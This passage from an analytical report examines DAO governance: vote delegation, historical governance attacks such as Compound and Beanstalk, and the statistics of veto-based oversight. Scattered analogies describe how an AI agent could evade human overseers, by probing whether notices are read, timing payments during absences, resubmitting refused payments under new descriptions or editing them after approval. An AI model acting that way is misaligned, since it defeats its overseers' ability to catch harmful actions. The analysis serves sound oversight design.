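Delegation therefore makes concentration worse in some DAOs without being its main cause. Pahari and colleagues think part of the problem is that a wallet can usually name only one delegate. In their sample, only 0x, a token-trading protocol, lets a wallet divide its votes among several delegates, and its delegated power was less concentrated. One DAO is weak evidence, but the change looks easy to try elsewhere.

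Some holders give their votes away as a side effect of earning income. At Curve, Angle, Balancer and Frax, holders get the most voting power and the largest share of profits by locking up their tokens for as long as four years (one year at Balancer). Intermediaries will lock the tokens for them, keep the votes, and give them a substitute token they can sell at any time. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex controlled 53% of the voting power at Curve and 46% at Frax, while StakeDAO had 57% at Angle and Aura 65% at Balancer. An ordinary delegator can name someone else, but these holders have to sell the substitute on the market, often at a large discount, to get the original token back. This makes it less surprising that so few organizations could decide Curve's vote on Swiss Stake.

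Bongaerts and colleagues followed 84 wallets that had ranked among the five largest voters in at least one of 48 Uniswap votes between September 2020 and April 2022. On average, the largest voter cast 46% of the votes. Wallets that had made proposals attracted about 59 times as many delegated votes as those that hadn't, which suggests that holders reward visible work. But for each additional 1% of votes a wallet had of its own, it attracted about 1.6% fewer from others. Bongaerts and colleagues suggest that holders prefer delegates who aren't already powerful. The drawback is that votes go to people with a small *G*, who lose little if a bad proposal passes.

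Affiliates of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invested early in Uniswap, received thousands of times as many delegated votes as other wallets. The multiple shouldn't be taken literally, because most wallets had no delegated votes on most days. The list of affiliates comes from a16z's announcement of its token delegation program, so a16z presumably supplied many of their votes. In the eleven binding votes a16z took part in, an affiliate opposed it once. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect "window dressing", but they also report that unaffiliated large voters agreed with one another about as often. The agreement alone therefore doesn't prove control, but delegates are still a weak check on a firm that can withdraw their votes.

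Messias and Ide studied whether delegates care about the same things as the people they represent. They collected posts from 14 DAO forums, matched 391 authors to blockchain addresses, and used a language model to extract each author's interests. These fell into five groups, including one concerned mostly with budgets and another with new projects. They write in their abstract that delegations often don't match holders' priorities, but they only identify the groups and report no rate of mismatch. They are more convincing about how mismatches could arise. Tally's website lets users rank delegates by voting power or number of delegators, but offers little help in finding one who shares their views. That probably steers new votes to delegates who already have many, although Messias and Ide did not test what happens when the ranking changes.

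Concentrated votes matter most when the people who cast them want something different from everyone else. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study of 570 DAOs in *Management Science*, found that when voting concentration (HHI) was one standard deviation higher, the value of deposits on the DAO's platform grew 3.9 percentage points less the following week. Growth was slowest where a large holder had a medium-sized share, enough to swing votes easily but too little to bear most of the damage from a harmful decision. A delegate with many votes and few tokens is in a similar position. This is a correlation, though, and trouble on a platform could drive away both deposits and small voters.

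### Whether delegates replace the attention they save

Liu, Lu and Lu (2025), in *The Impact of Delegation Mechanism on Governance Participation in DAOs*, found that delegation reduced users' participation. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in participation at Lido, the control, from the change at MakerDAO, which introduced delegation. If participation had fallen by ten points at MakerDAO and by four at Lido over the same period, for example, they would have attributed six points of the fall to delegation. They also found that a DAO's power structure and division of tasks might weaken the effect.

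The comparison has only one DAO on each side, so it can't separate the effect of delegation from anything else that changed at MakerDAO in those months. Part of the decline may also be intended, since the purpose of delegating is to let holders stop voting. The effect on oversight depends on whether delegates' reading of proposals makes up for the reading that holders no longer do, which a count of participants doesn't measure. Earlier research that Messias and Ide cite found that becoming a delegate makes people more active in governance but can also make them follow the majority. Following the majority is a problem for oversight because stopping a harmful proposal with a comfortable lead requires someone to go against it.

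### Trust, then less monitoring

Even a delegate who starts out diligent may not stay that way. Fabi and colleagues analyze this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal, here the token holders) relies on another (the agent, here the delegate) whose effort it can't fully observe. In their model a delegate is either honest or malicious, and holders can't tell which. At each governance vote, a malicious delegate in charge may attack and take the treasury. If nothing happens, holders become more trusting, following Bayes' rule:

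odds of malice after a quiet vote = odds before × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the probability that a malicious delegate would have attacked at that vote. Suppose holders start with a 20% suspicion, which is odds of one to four. If a malicious delegate would attack half the time, three quiet votes reduce the suspicion to 3%.

Holders can also pay a cost *c* to find out which of two delegates is better. Doing so is worth

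*P* × (1 − *θ*) × *D*

where *P* is the chance that the holder's vote decides who governs, *θ* is how often an uninformed holder picks the better delegate anyway, and *D* is how much the holder gains from having the better one. As a delegate's reputation improves, there is less to gain from checking. Once the value of checking falls below *c*, holders stop, and a malicious delegate who has been waiting for this can attack at the next vote. The treasury collapses, a new delegate arrives with no reputation, and holders start monitoring again. In simulations the cycle repeats.

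The model also implies that good work is weak evidence that a delegate is honest. A malicious delegate gains from a growing treasury just as an honest one does, but also hopes to steal it. Fabi and colleagues show that malicious delegates may therefore work harder than honest ones, so holders can't expose them by demanding results. This depends partly on anonymity, because a thief who can return under a new name has less to lose.

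A clean record is less reassuring when *q*, the chance that a malicious delegate attacks in a given vote, is low. If holders are watching closely and a malicious delegate would attack 5% of the time, three votes without an attack lower the probability that the delegate is malicious only from 20% to 18%. A long record of good behavior under close supervision is weak evidence of how a delegate or an AI agent will behave when supervision ends.

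The reasoning behind the model is stronger than the historical evidence for it. Fabi and colleagues looked at 31 platforms and found 15 attempts to drain a treasury. Their paper, an early version, describes the attempts in one place as misconduct by delegates and in another as the work of "previously unaffiliated outsiders". If the attackers were outsiders, the cases show that inattention is dangerous, but not that delegates betray the people who trusted them. The cycle can also happen without theft, because a delegate whom nobody checks can stop reading proposals, and a routine yes vote looks the same whether or not the delegate has read the proposal.

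### One careful reader or nine careless ones

The nine employees can stop an AI agent's payment if three of them object within 48 hours. Suppose each has a 20% chance of reading a given notice, independently of the others, and everyone who reads a notice about a harmful payment objects. The chance that at least three object is about 26%. Now suppose six of them assign their objections to a seventh, who reads 90% of notices. That person has seven objections and can stop a payment alone, so the chance of a veto rises to 90%. Delegation helps here because the delegate is more likely to read the notice and doesn't need two other people to object before the window closes.

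When the delegate goes on vacation, only two employees can still object. A veto takes three, so the chance of one is zero, compared with 26% when nobody had delegated. The chance is also zero if the delegate doesn't object because they have a stake in the payment, or because the agent writes its notices in a way they never question. The six who delegated have stopped reading the notices, so they may not find out.

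On these numbers, delegation is still the better choice as long as the delegate would catch more than 26% of harmful payments. An honest delegate who is at work should easily do that, but the average doesn't show when the failures happen. Nine careless readers miss harmful payments more or less at random, while a single delegate misses all of them during an absence. Anyone who knows the dates can hold a harmful payment until the delegate is away.

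The company could reduce this risk by letting the six object even after they have delegated, and by automatically returning responsibility for objecting to them when the delegate goes quiet. Cardano's 100-day inactivity limit is far too long for a 48-hour window. Two missed notices in a row might be a more sensible trigger, provided that someone tells the six they are responsible again.

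## Governance attacks and the step at which oversight failed

A delegate's absence does no harm until someone makes a harmful proposal. In a governance attack, someone deliberately uses a DAO's own voting rules to take its funds or control against its members' interests. The attacker may not need to break any code, because it can be enough to buy tokens on an exchange, propose sending the treasury to their own address, vote yes, and wait for the contract to transfer the funds.

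Other token holders can vote against an attacker's proposal. When they fail to stop an attack, the public record often shows which step of the veto failed: noticing the proposal, judging it, gathering enough objectors or acting in time.

### What an attack costs

The framework in a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them* comes down to a subtraction (a16z crypto is the part of Andreessen Horowitz that invests in blockchain projects):

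profit = value of the attack − cost of acquiring votes − cost of carrying it out

The attacker needs enough yes votes to meet the quorum and outnumber the votes against. Suppose the invented lending DAO holds $6 million in dollar-pegged tokens, besides its own governance tokens, and one proposal can send all of it anywhere. Buying so many governance tokens pushes up their price, so the attacker pays an average of $5 each. After the theft, the attacker resells them for $1 each, so each vote costs a net $4.

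At 4% turnout, the other holders cast 400,000 votes. If all of them vote no, the attacker needs 400,001 tokens, which also meets the quorum of 400,000. These tokens cost about $1.6 million, leaving a profit of about $4.4 million. At 20% turnout, the attacker needs 2,000,001 tokens, which cost $8 million, so the attack loses $2 million. The attack breaks even at 15% turnout. To reach 20%, holders would have to activate more tokens than the 1.5 million that are active now.

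This assumes that everyone who votes recognizes the theft. If the other holders cast *T* votes and a share *d* of those votes oppose the proposal, the attacker needs more than *T* × (2*d* − 1) votes to pass it, and the yes votes must also meet the quorum.

| Other holders' turnout | Share of them voting no | Tokens the attacker needs | Net cost of votes | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
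| 4% | 100% | 400,001 | $1.6 million | $4.4 million |
| 20% | 100% | 2,000,001 | $8 million | −$2 million |
| 20% | 60% | 400,001 | $1.6 million | $4.4 million |

A 20% turnout in which two in five voters are fooled is no better a defense than a 4% turnout in which nobody is, because in both cases the attacker has to overcome a margin of 4% of all eligible votes. If fewer than half of the voters see through the proposal, the attacker needs only the votes required to submit it.

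The cost of an attack depends on the price of each vote as well as the number of votes needed. Where a DAO fixes voting power when voting opens, an attacker can vote and then sell the tokens before their price collapses. If the hypothetical attacker resold at $4.50 instead of $1, two million votes would cost a net $1 million, and the theft would be profitable even at 20% turnout. Making voters lock up their tokens is meant to prevent this, and at least 15 of the 48 DAOs studied by Pahari and colleagues do so. In the model in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, the price per token also rises with the size of the purchase, so a token that is hard to trade protects its DAO. An attacker who already owns many tokens needs to buy fewer, but also loses more when the price falls.

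Borrowing tokens avoids the loss on resale, and renting votes can cost even less. In April 2025 a user paid about $10,000 for 19.3 million votes at Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The tokens behind those votes were worth about 650 times as much. At the same ratio of price to token value, two million votes in the invented DAO would cost around $15,000, so 20% turnout would not deter an attacker.

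The rented Arbitrum votes supported a candidate for an oversight committee rather than a proposal to steal funds, and the candidate still did not finish in the top three. In the forum thread *DAO Discussion*, some delegates attributed this to high participation by other voters, which diluted the rented votes. Token owners would also presumably hesitate to rent out votes for a proposal that would make their own tokens worthless.

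*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch et al., 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, compares treasuries with voting power at 26 DAOs. On average, holders used 5% of the token supply in recent votes. Excluding each DAO's own tokens, which would lose value in an attack, only Ampleforth's treasury was worth more than all its delegated votes. But an attacker has to beat only the votes cast. At Gitcoin, the treasury was worth 41% of the delegated votes and holders usually cast about 34% of them, so, ignoring price effects, an attack at ordinary turnout could have paid for itself.

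### Nobody was looking

On 9 February 2022, someone submitted a proposal to the Build Finance DAO that would give them the power to create new tokens. Members noticed it and urged others in the DAO's chat channel to vote no, and it failed. The next day, as Feichtinger and colleagues recount, the attacker moved their tokens to another wallet and tried again. This time nobody noticed, and the proposal passed. The attacker then created tokens, swapped them for other assets on several exchanges, and took about $470,000.

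The members' general interest in governance is unlikely to have changed overnight, yet they defeated the attack once somebody raised the alarm. A low average turnout would therefore have been a poor guide to what they could do. The first vote did not show that the DAO was safe, either.

The DAO of Synthetify, a protocol on the Solana blockchain, had been inactive since December 2022 when an attacker bought more of its tokens than the three largest holders had. The attacker then submitted more than 20 spam proposals over two months to test whether anyone was paying attention. Each stayed open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. In October 2023 the attacker submitted another proposal, with hidden code that withdrew the DAO's funds. It passed without opposition, and the DAO lost about $230,000.

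Seven days was enough time to object, and two months of strange proposals had given ample warning, so a longer objection window would probably have made no difference. An AI agent that can tell whether anyone opens its notices could likewise test whether its overseers are paying attention, perhaps without meaning to.

A guardian with veto power still has to notice an attack in order to stop it. In September 2021 an attacker bought 4% of the tokens of Yuan Finance, passed a proposal that handed over control, and took about $280,000. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that somebody could have vetoed the proposal but did not. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the protocol's original developers did veto later attempts on the treasury, so the guardians could evidently block an attack once they knew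 about it.

### Voters approved a disguised attack

Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. In May 2023 its token holders approved a new proposal. According to White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, it would supposedly have penalized participants who cheated. The proposal closely resembled one they had accepted before, but the attacker had added a function that could destroy its contract.

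After the vote, the attacker used the function to destroy the contract and put different code in its place. Holders' approval of the old code now applied to the new code. The attacker gained 1.2 million votes, enough for majority control. White puts the attack at about $1.1 million. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) likewise describes an imitation of an earlier proposal with a few malicious lines added. A day after the takeover, the attacker submitted a proposal that appeared to undo it.

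More voters like the ones who took part would only have increased the majority. To stop the attack, somebody would have had to read the code, find the self-destruct function, and ask why a penalty for cheating needed one. The votes don't show how many people read only the description and how many read the code but missed the danger, so oversight could have failed at either the reading or the judging step. In either case, people had noticed the proposal, and the DAO had enough votes to reject it.

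A rule that cancels the approval whenever the code changes would have blocked this particular trick. Similarly, an overseer's approval of an AI agent's payment gives little protection if the agent can edit the recipient afterwards.

Oversight can fail even when voters judge a proposal correctly, if the voting system records their votes wrongly. For almost four months in 2021, a bug on Tally's website turned votes against a proposal into votes for it, according to Feichtinger and colleagues. Voters could not easily read the transaction they were signing, and they could not change a vote once it was on the blockchain. There is no evidence that the bug changed an outcome, but while it lasted, getting more objectors to vote through the website would have helped the proposal they opposed.

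### Compound's last half hour

In July 2024, a group led by a pseudonymous investor called Humpy tried to move about $24 million from Compound's treasury into a private vault, as reported in DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808 to hold an entire crypto project*. Proposal 289 was the group's third such proposal. Holders had defeated the first two, but each proposal drew fewer votes against it than the one before.

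The group had spent four months building up tokens in 29 wallets. Pahari and colleagues traced 563,790 tokens to exchanges and another 118,089 to loans from Compound's own lending service. People on the forum suspected that the group had about 325,000, less than half the true figure.

Until 34 minutes before voting closed, the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favor, short of the 400,000 it needed for a quorum. Then 563,591 more arrived, the last eight minutes before the end. It passed with 682,191 votes in favor, a margin of fewer than 50,000. The number of tokens the group bought and borrowed is within a few hundred of the number of yes votes, so the group seems to have had almost no other support and no tokens left in reserve.

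Turnout was high by Compound's standards. The votes against alone came to more than 6% of the token supply, whereas Feichtinger and colleagues had measured an average total turnout of about 5% there a few months earlier. The opponents had noticed the proposal and argued against it on the forum. They gathered slightly too few objectors because they could not see how many they needed until it was nearly too late to find them.

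Pahari and colleagues think opposition fell because two earlier defeats had led voters to expect a third. This is plausible, although nobody seems to have asked the holders who did not vote. Another 50,000 votes against, or 0.5% of the supply, would have stopped the proposal. More time would probably have stopped it too. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and on the last day Lido accepts only votes against.

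The group won under Compound's own rules, so calling this an attack requires a judgment about the members' interests. The votes against the proposal and the hostility on the forum support that judgment. The group later agreed to a truce and returned the tokens, and Compound appointed a guardian who could veto proposals.

Compound also allocated voting tokens to delegates through a program called the Delegate Race. DL News reports that a later proposal to recall the tokens failed, with almost 70% of votes against. One anonymous delegate called the allocation a "bulwark against DAO capture", but delegates who benefited from the program were among those voting to keep it. A DAO can make outside capture more expensive by giving insiders more votes, but this also makes the insiders harder to remove.

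### Seconds at Beanstalk, days at Moonwell

The attack on Beanstalk, which issued a dollar-pegged token, left no time for a human to respond once the attacker had the votes. On 17 April 2022 the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. Flash loans require no collateral, but the borrower must repay them within the same blockchain transaction. The attacker used the money to gain a two-thirds majority, which was enough to execute a proposal immediately under an emergency rule. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) write in *Perils of current DAO governance* that the attack took 13 seconds.

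The proposal's description said it would donate money to Ukraine, so reading it beforehand might not have helped either. Higher turnout would have forced the attacker to borrow more, but flash loans are so cheap that this hardly matters until lenders run out of tokens. A delay is much more effective, because a flash loan cannot supply the votes if the attacker has to hold the tokens from one block to the next. But a one-block delay, which several DAOs in Feichtinger and colleagues' survey use, doesn't give holders time to hear about a proposal and activate their tokens before the vote.

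On 24 March 2026 an attacker bought 40.17 million governance tokens of Moonwell, a lending protocol, on the Moonriver network. The tokens cost about $1,808 and just exceeded the quorum of 40 million, according to MEXC's *Moonwell is battling a governance attack* (2026). The attacker bought the tokens, submitted a proposal and voted it past quorum in 11 minutes. According to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026), the proposal would have given the attacker control of seven lending markets, putting about $1.08 million of users' money at risk. That is nearly 600 times what the attacker spent on the tokens.

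The tokens were cheap because there was little demand for them, but they still gave their holders control over other people's deposits. High turnout would be a weak financial defense at such prices. Even ten times as many votes would cost under $20,000 if the price stayed the same, although buying that many would raise the price, probably by a lot.

Moonwell's holders had time to respond. Voting ran until 27 March, and DL News reported that 68% of votes were against the proposal by the 26th. Blockful, a security firm, warned that the attacker might have more tokens in hidden wallets and use them in the last block, much as Humpy's group had voted late at Compound. It urged Moonwell to use its "Break Glass Guardian", a group of keyholders who could take control from the attacker before the proposal executed. Both news reports appeared before voting closed, so they show how little the attempt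 cost and how quickly opponents gathered, but not whether the vote would have been enough to stop it.

Holders created that guardian in October 2022, in a vote that drew 6.25 million tokens, according to Goverland (2022), an app for following DAO votes. The attacker in 2026 had more than six times as many tokens, so those holders could not have outvoted the attacker by themselves, but they had appointed a guardian that might not need to. Noticing a problem quickly is not enough when every remedy has to go through a vote. Earlier in 2026, Moonwell contributors caught a pricing error in four minutes, but fixing it took a five-day vote and timelock, according to The Defiant.

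### Attacks that people stopped

Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management protocol, survived two governance attacks in one week in November 2023. The first attacker bought tokens over ten hours, proposed taking control of the DAO's remaining assets, voted, and sold the tokens. One of the founders called on holders to vote no, and they narrowly defeated the proposal. Selling early also left the attacker below the minimum holding for a proposer, so anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did.

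Six days later, another attacker tried with more tokens, and this time there were too few votes against the proposal to defeat it. The members had expected a second attempt, and a day earlier they had submitted their own proposal to lock the assets away forever. The attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on it. If neither side backed down, the assets would be lost to everyone. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck and unorthodox proposals. The DAO then handed control of its assets to a small group of former contributors.

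Guardians stopped other attacks more simply, by cancelling the proposals. In July 2022 the team behind Yam Finance cancelled a proposal with a false description after someone reported suspicious activity, saving a treasury of about $3.1 million. At Venus, in September 2021, a proposer offered supporters a share of $29 million in tokens and won the vote, but the developers cancelled the proposal. Higher turnout might have made matters worse there, because the proposer was paying people to vote yes.

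In December 2023 someone submitted a list of transactions to Kleros, a DAO that settles disputes, using a custom contract that probably kept Kleros's notification system from reporting the list. Members found it anyway and submitted a competing list, and Kleros's own court chose theirs. The sum at stake was 46 ether. Any oversight scheme that depends on alerts is open to the same tactic, because an attacker who knows what triggers an alert will try to avoid it.

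Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks that used purchased tokens, and they write that in each of the five that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. This is some evidence for guardians, but it doesn't show that they stopped the attacks. If the five include Indexed Finance, the claim is also hard to reconcile with Feichtinger and colleagues' account, in which voters defeated the first attempt and the DAO appointed its keyholders only afterwards.

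Stopping one attempt may not be enough, because an attacker who still has the tokens can try again. If holders have an independent 90% chance of defeating each attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27% over three attempts and 65% over ten. At Build Finance and Compound, fewer people responded to the later attempts, so the holders' odds worsened. An agent that can resubmit a refused payment under a new description puts its overseers in a similar position, even if it doesn't intend to wear them down.

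### What more voters would have changed

| Case | Step that failed | Loss | Would more votes against have been likely to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Finance, 2022 | Notice | $470,000 | Yes, but someone had to warn holders |
| Synthetify, 2023 | Notice | $230,000 | Perhaps, though the attacker had more tokens than the three largest holders |
| Yuan Finance, 2021 | Notice, by voters and guardian | About $280,000 | Yes, with more than the attacker's 4% of supply |
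| Tornado Cash, 2023 | Read or judge | About $1.1 million | Yes, but ordinary turnout would not have supplied them |
| Compound, 2024 | Gather objectors | None in the end ($24 million at risk) | Yes, about 50,000 more |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | Stop in time | $182 million | Hardly, because the attacker could borrow more |

Higher turnout helps most when an attacker has to buy votes at close to market value and the other voters can recognize the theft. Compound fits this best. At Build Finance and Yuan, regular voters who read the proposals would probably have been enough to stop the attacks. At Tornado Cash, higher turnout without more careful reading would have changed nothing.

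The table covers votes against because higher turnout can add votes to either side. The outcome also depends on who votes and when. Build Finance needed its objectors to vote on 10 February, and Compound needed another 50,000 votes against before the final minutes. A DAO could double its average turnout on routine proposals and still fail to stop either kind of attack. With ordinary turnout, it might stop both if it had a reliable alarm and extra voting time after a late swing.

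### The attacks missing from the record

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents by searching papers, audits, news, blogs and social media, and by talking to experts. This method only finds incidents that somebody noticed, so it might miss small thefts from abandoned DAOs and attempts that failed before anyone recognized them as attacks. Madhwal and colleagues decline to estimate from their own cases how often attacks happen.

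Pahari and colleagues narrowed the record further by keeping only the 16 of the 28 incidents that a change in governance rules would have prevented. They excluded spam and disguised proposals as failures of diligence. This makes sense for a study of rules, but it removes many of the cases in which people looked at a proposal and misjudged it. The remaining sample will tend to overstate how useful vetoes and voting delays are compared with careful reading.

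The absence of an attack does not show that a defense works either. Suppose that 5% of DAOs suffer a theft over some period, regardless of turnout. Ten high-turnout DAOs would then have about a 60% chance of seeing no theft, and somebody might wrongly credit their voters with preventing it. Attackers also look for cheap votes and accessible money, so they may avoid a well-guarded DAO without leaving any trace of having considered it.

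Pahari and colleagues found seven DAOs, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, with the same three weaknesses that the group exploited at Compound: anyone could buy votes, nothing prevented a last-minute swing, and nobody could veto the result. None of the seven appears in Feichtinger and colleagues' list as the victim of a theft. The same was true of Compound in June 2024, a month before Proposal 289, when the only attack on it in the list was one that had failed.

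ENS also had a weakness, found by Blockful in March 2024 before anyone exploited it. It could have led to a theft of about $150 million, according to netto.eth, who proposed paying the firm for its work and so had a reason to stress the danger. ENS then set up the Security Council whose renewal later failed. Feichtinger and colleagues' figures from the end of March suggest that simply comparing the treasury's value with that of the delegated votes could easily miss such a danger. Excluding ENS's own tokens, the treasury was worth only a tenth as much as the delegated votes, which would make an attack look unprofitable.

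Ampleforth, by contrast, looked like an obvious target. Its treasury, again excluding its own tokens, was worth five times as much as all its delegated votes, and it is one of the seven DAOs with Compound's weaknesses. Nobody robbed it, perhaps partly because the tokens for sale on Uniswap amounted to only a tenth of the votes its holders usually cast, although other exchanges may have had more. Four addresses also each held more tokens than holders had delegated in total, so the owner of any one could have taken over the DAO or blocked somebody else from doing so. Its safety may have depended more on what those owners chose to do than on voters watching proposals.

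## Letting actions pass unless someone objects

In most of these attacks, the attacker needed yes votes, and not voting helped block the proposal until it reached its quorum. Some DAOs have given up that protection for routine business and let proposals pass by default after a waiting period. They call this optimistic governance because it assumes most proposals are fine.

Low turnout is often the reason blockchain projects start letting actions pass unless someone objects. According to Lido's *Guide to Easy Track*, its routine votes often struggled to attract enough attention to pass, even when they only confirmed an existing consensus. Lido's *Increasing number of active Easy Track motions run simultaneously* (2023) records one such vote. Holders cast 48.6 million votes, almost all of them for one of two proposed increases, but the vote missed its quorum by 0.14% of the token supply.

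### Two voting contracts and one timelock

Tally's *Optimistic governance* describes a design with two voting contracts, called governors, attached to a single timelock. The Optimistic Governor can add actions to the timelock, and the Veto Governor can cancel them. A proposal goes through four steps:

1. The proposer shares a draft, and reviewers check its code and confirm who wrote it.
2. A council of technical experts and community representatives votes. In Tally's example, four of six members must agree. The Optimistic Governor then puts the proposal into the timelock.
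3. Members and delegates have a window, typically seven days, in which to vote for a veto. The Veto Governor cancels the proposal only if the veto vote reaches a quorum and votes for the veto outnumber votes in support of the proposal.
4. If the veto falls short, the proposal executes when the timelock expires.

A veto vote that finishes after the timelock expires is too late, as a second ordinary proposal to cancel a payment would be. If the timelock lasts seven days, the veto vote takes six, and a member has to start it, that member has one day to notice the proposal and do so.

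Votes in support count against a veto, so an attacker who has bought tokens could wait until the last minutes to vote and then outvote the objectors, much as Humpy's group did in Compound's approval vote.

Tally recommends the design only for maintenance and technical proposals, and a council has approved each one before the objection window opens, so the veto is a second check. A company that lets an AI agent pay anyone unless employees object has a similar window, but nobody approves the payments before it opens.

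### A threshold nobody can reach

The invented lending DAO could not approve any action under a quorum of 20% of supply, because its holders have activated only 15%. If vetoes required the same quorum, holders could not block any action either.

If the 11 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues found with unreachable quorums switched to optimistic governance and kept the same quorum for vetoes, every proposal would pass because no veto could reach quorum. The fault would also be harder to notice. When a DAO can't approve anything, the people it hasn't paid soon complain, but under optimistic governance it would appear to run smoothly until someone needed to veto a proposal.

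A veto threshold can also be too high to reach in practice. The median DAO's turnout is 4.3% of supply, so a veto that needed 10% of supply would take more than twice the usual number of votes, all from objectors.

### How likely a veto is

Suppose *n* overseers each have a probability *p* of looking at a harmful action and objecting to it, independently of one another, and a veto takes *k* objections. The chance of a veto is

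P(veto) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. When one objection is enough, this reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The probability *p* covers noticing, reading and judging. Someone who reads one notice in ten and recognizes half of the harmful actions they describe has a *p* of 5%. With 20 such overseers, 64% of harmful actions draw at least one objection, but only 0.26%, or about one in 390, draw at least five.

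Fixing this by adding people would take many more overseers. If *p* stays at 5%, a 90% chance of a veto requires 45 overseers when one objection is enough and about 160 when five are needed. The original 20 could also reach 90% under the five-objection rule if each raised *p* to about 36%.

Letting any one overseer stop an action blocks more harmful actions, but it also blocks more harmless ones. If each of the 20 overseers objects to 1% of harmless actions, this rule stops 18% of them. Requiring two objections cuts that to 1.7%, but it also cuts the chance of stopping a harmful action from 64% to 26%.

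Another way to limit the damage from mistaken objections is to have them start a discussion or a vote rather than cancel the action. L2BEAT, which monitors networks built on Ethereum, describes an example from Arbitrum in its *Governance Review 100*. A July 2026 proposal set out rules for using AI tools in Arbitrum's governance discussions. The rules would take effect after 14 days unless delegates with at least 5% of delegated votes objected, in which case the rules would go to an ordinary vote.

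### When overseers are absent together

The formula assumes that overseers are absent independently of one another, but holidays and broken alerts make everyone absent at once. If the alert fails for everyone one time in five, the chance that at least one of the 20 objects falls from 64% to 51%. Hiring more overseers can't raise it above 80%, because no one receives an alert that fails.

Overseers can also all start paying attention at the same time. Suppose the 20 overseers normally ignore everything, but somebody raises a public alarm about one harmful action in ten, and each overseer then has a 50% chance of objecting. The average overseer still objects to 5% of harmful actions, but the chance of a veto is very different.

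| Objections needed | Veto chance, 5% each, independent | Veto chance, alarm one time in ten | Harmless actions stopped, 1% each, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 9.9% | under 0.001% |

Clustered attention makes a one-objector rule much less effective, because the objectors all turn up for the same few actions. It makes a five-objector rule about 39 times as effective, though still poor. You can't tell from average turnout whether attention is clustered. It seems to have been clustered at Build Finance, where members defeated an attack after a warning but missed its repeat the next day. A dependable alarm may therefore help a scheme that needs several objectors more than higher average attention would.

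An attacker who can choose the date is more likely to succeed than any of these averages suggest, since the chance of a veto on a public holiday may be close to zero. If an AI agent clears a backlog of payments while the office is closed, its riskiest payments may go out with the others, even if it didn't plan the timing.

### When everyone expects someone else to object

The calculation so far assumes that *p* doesn't depend on the number of overseers. But people who know that 19 others have received the same notice may leave it to them to object. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple version of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma.

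All *n* people in the model know about the danger, and any one of them can stop it at a personal cost *c*. If at least one does, everybody gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. A person who acts ends up with *b* − *c*. A person who waits gets *b* for free if any of the others acts, and nothing otherwise. Let *q* be the probability that any given person waits. If everyone behaves alike and nobody could do better by changing, acting and waiting must be equally attractive:

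*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1))

This gives *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that all *n* people wait is

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

Suppose the burden of acting, *c*, is a tenth of the benefit, *b*, that each person gets if someone acts. With two watchers, each acts 90% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 1%. With ten, each acts only about 23% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is 7.7%. Adding watchers makes failure more likely, but its probability never exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 10% here.

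That ceiling means the ratio of cost to benefit can matter more than the size of the group. The small holder in the earlier example would lose $200 to the fraudulent price-data firm and would spend $60 worth of time checking it. In an approval vote, checking was worth only 20 cents. If one objection is enough for a veto, checking is worth $200 whenever nobody else objects. The ratio *c*/*b* is then 0.3, so among many such holders the chance that nobody acts is about 30%.

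This is a large improvement, but it again assumes that the holders already suspect the firm. If only one proposal in 50 is harmful, a holder can expect to gain at most $4 from reading one, so nobody would pay $60 to do it, however low the veto threshold.

The model has other stable outcomes, in which one particular person always acts and everyone else relies on them. These avoid the failure, but only if people know who that person is. Making one employee responsible for each AI agent's payments would make this clear, but the veto would then depend on that employee, as with a delegate. Diekmann's formula also applies only when one objection is enough to block an action. With a higher threshold, a willing volunteer must also worry that too few others will join.

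### Lido's Easy Track

Lido sets a low threshold for blocking routine decisions. In its Easy Track system, a proposal passes unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO, Lido's governance token, object within 72 hours. Only certain committees and operators can make these proposals, and only of set types, such as funding a grants program or raising the limit on the deposits an operator handles. At most 20 proposals can be open at once, which limits how much an overseer has to read at a time.

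Lido's *LIP-3*, the proposal behind the current version, sums up the idea as "Easy to start – easy to reject." It also prevents the DAO from setting the objection threshold above 5% of supply or the window below 48 hours. Those limits rule out the worst settings, but a 5% threshold would still exceed the median DAO's entire turnout. If holders reject a motion, Lido alerts its main stakeholders so they can discuss it, according to Lido's *Optimizing DAO Governance with Easy Track*.

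The threshold amounts to five million tokens. A holder with that many can stop a motion alone, while someone with 1,000 needs 4,999 others with the same holding. In the formula, *k* is therefore 1 for a few people and too high for everyone else to meet.

Lido also lets holders object after the 72 hours, until somebody enacts the motion. But anyone may enact it, so this extra time can be short. Motion 309 drew no objections, and somebody enacted it 15 minutes after its window closed on 2 February 2023 (Lido, 2023). Judging by the motion's number, committees and operators had probably started about 300 motions by then, but the number doesn't show how many drew objections or were rejected.

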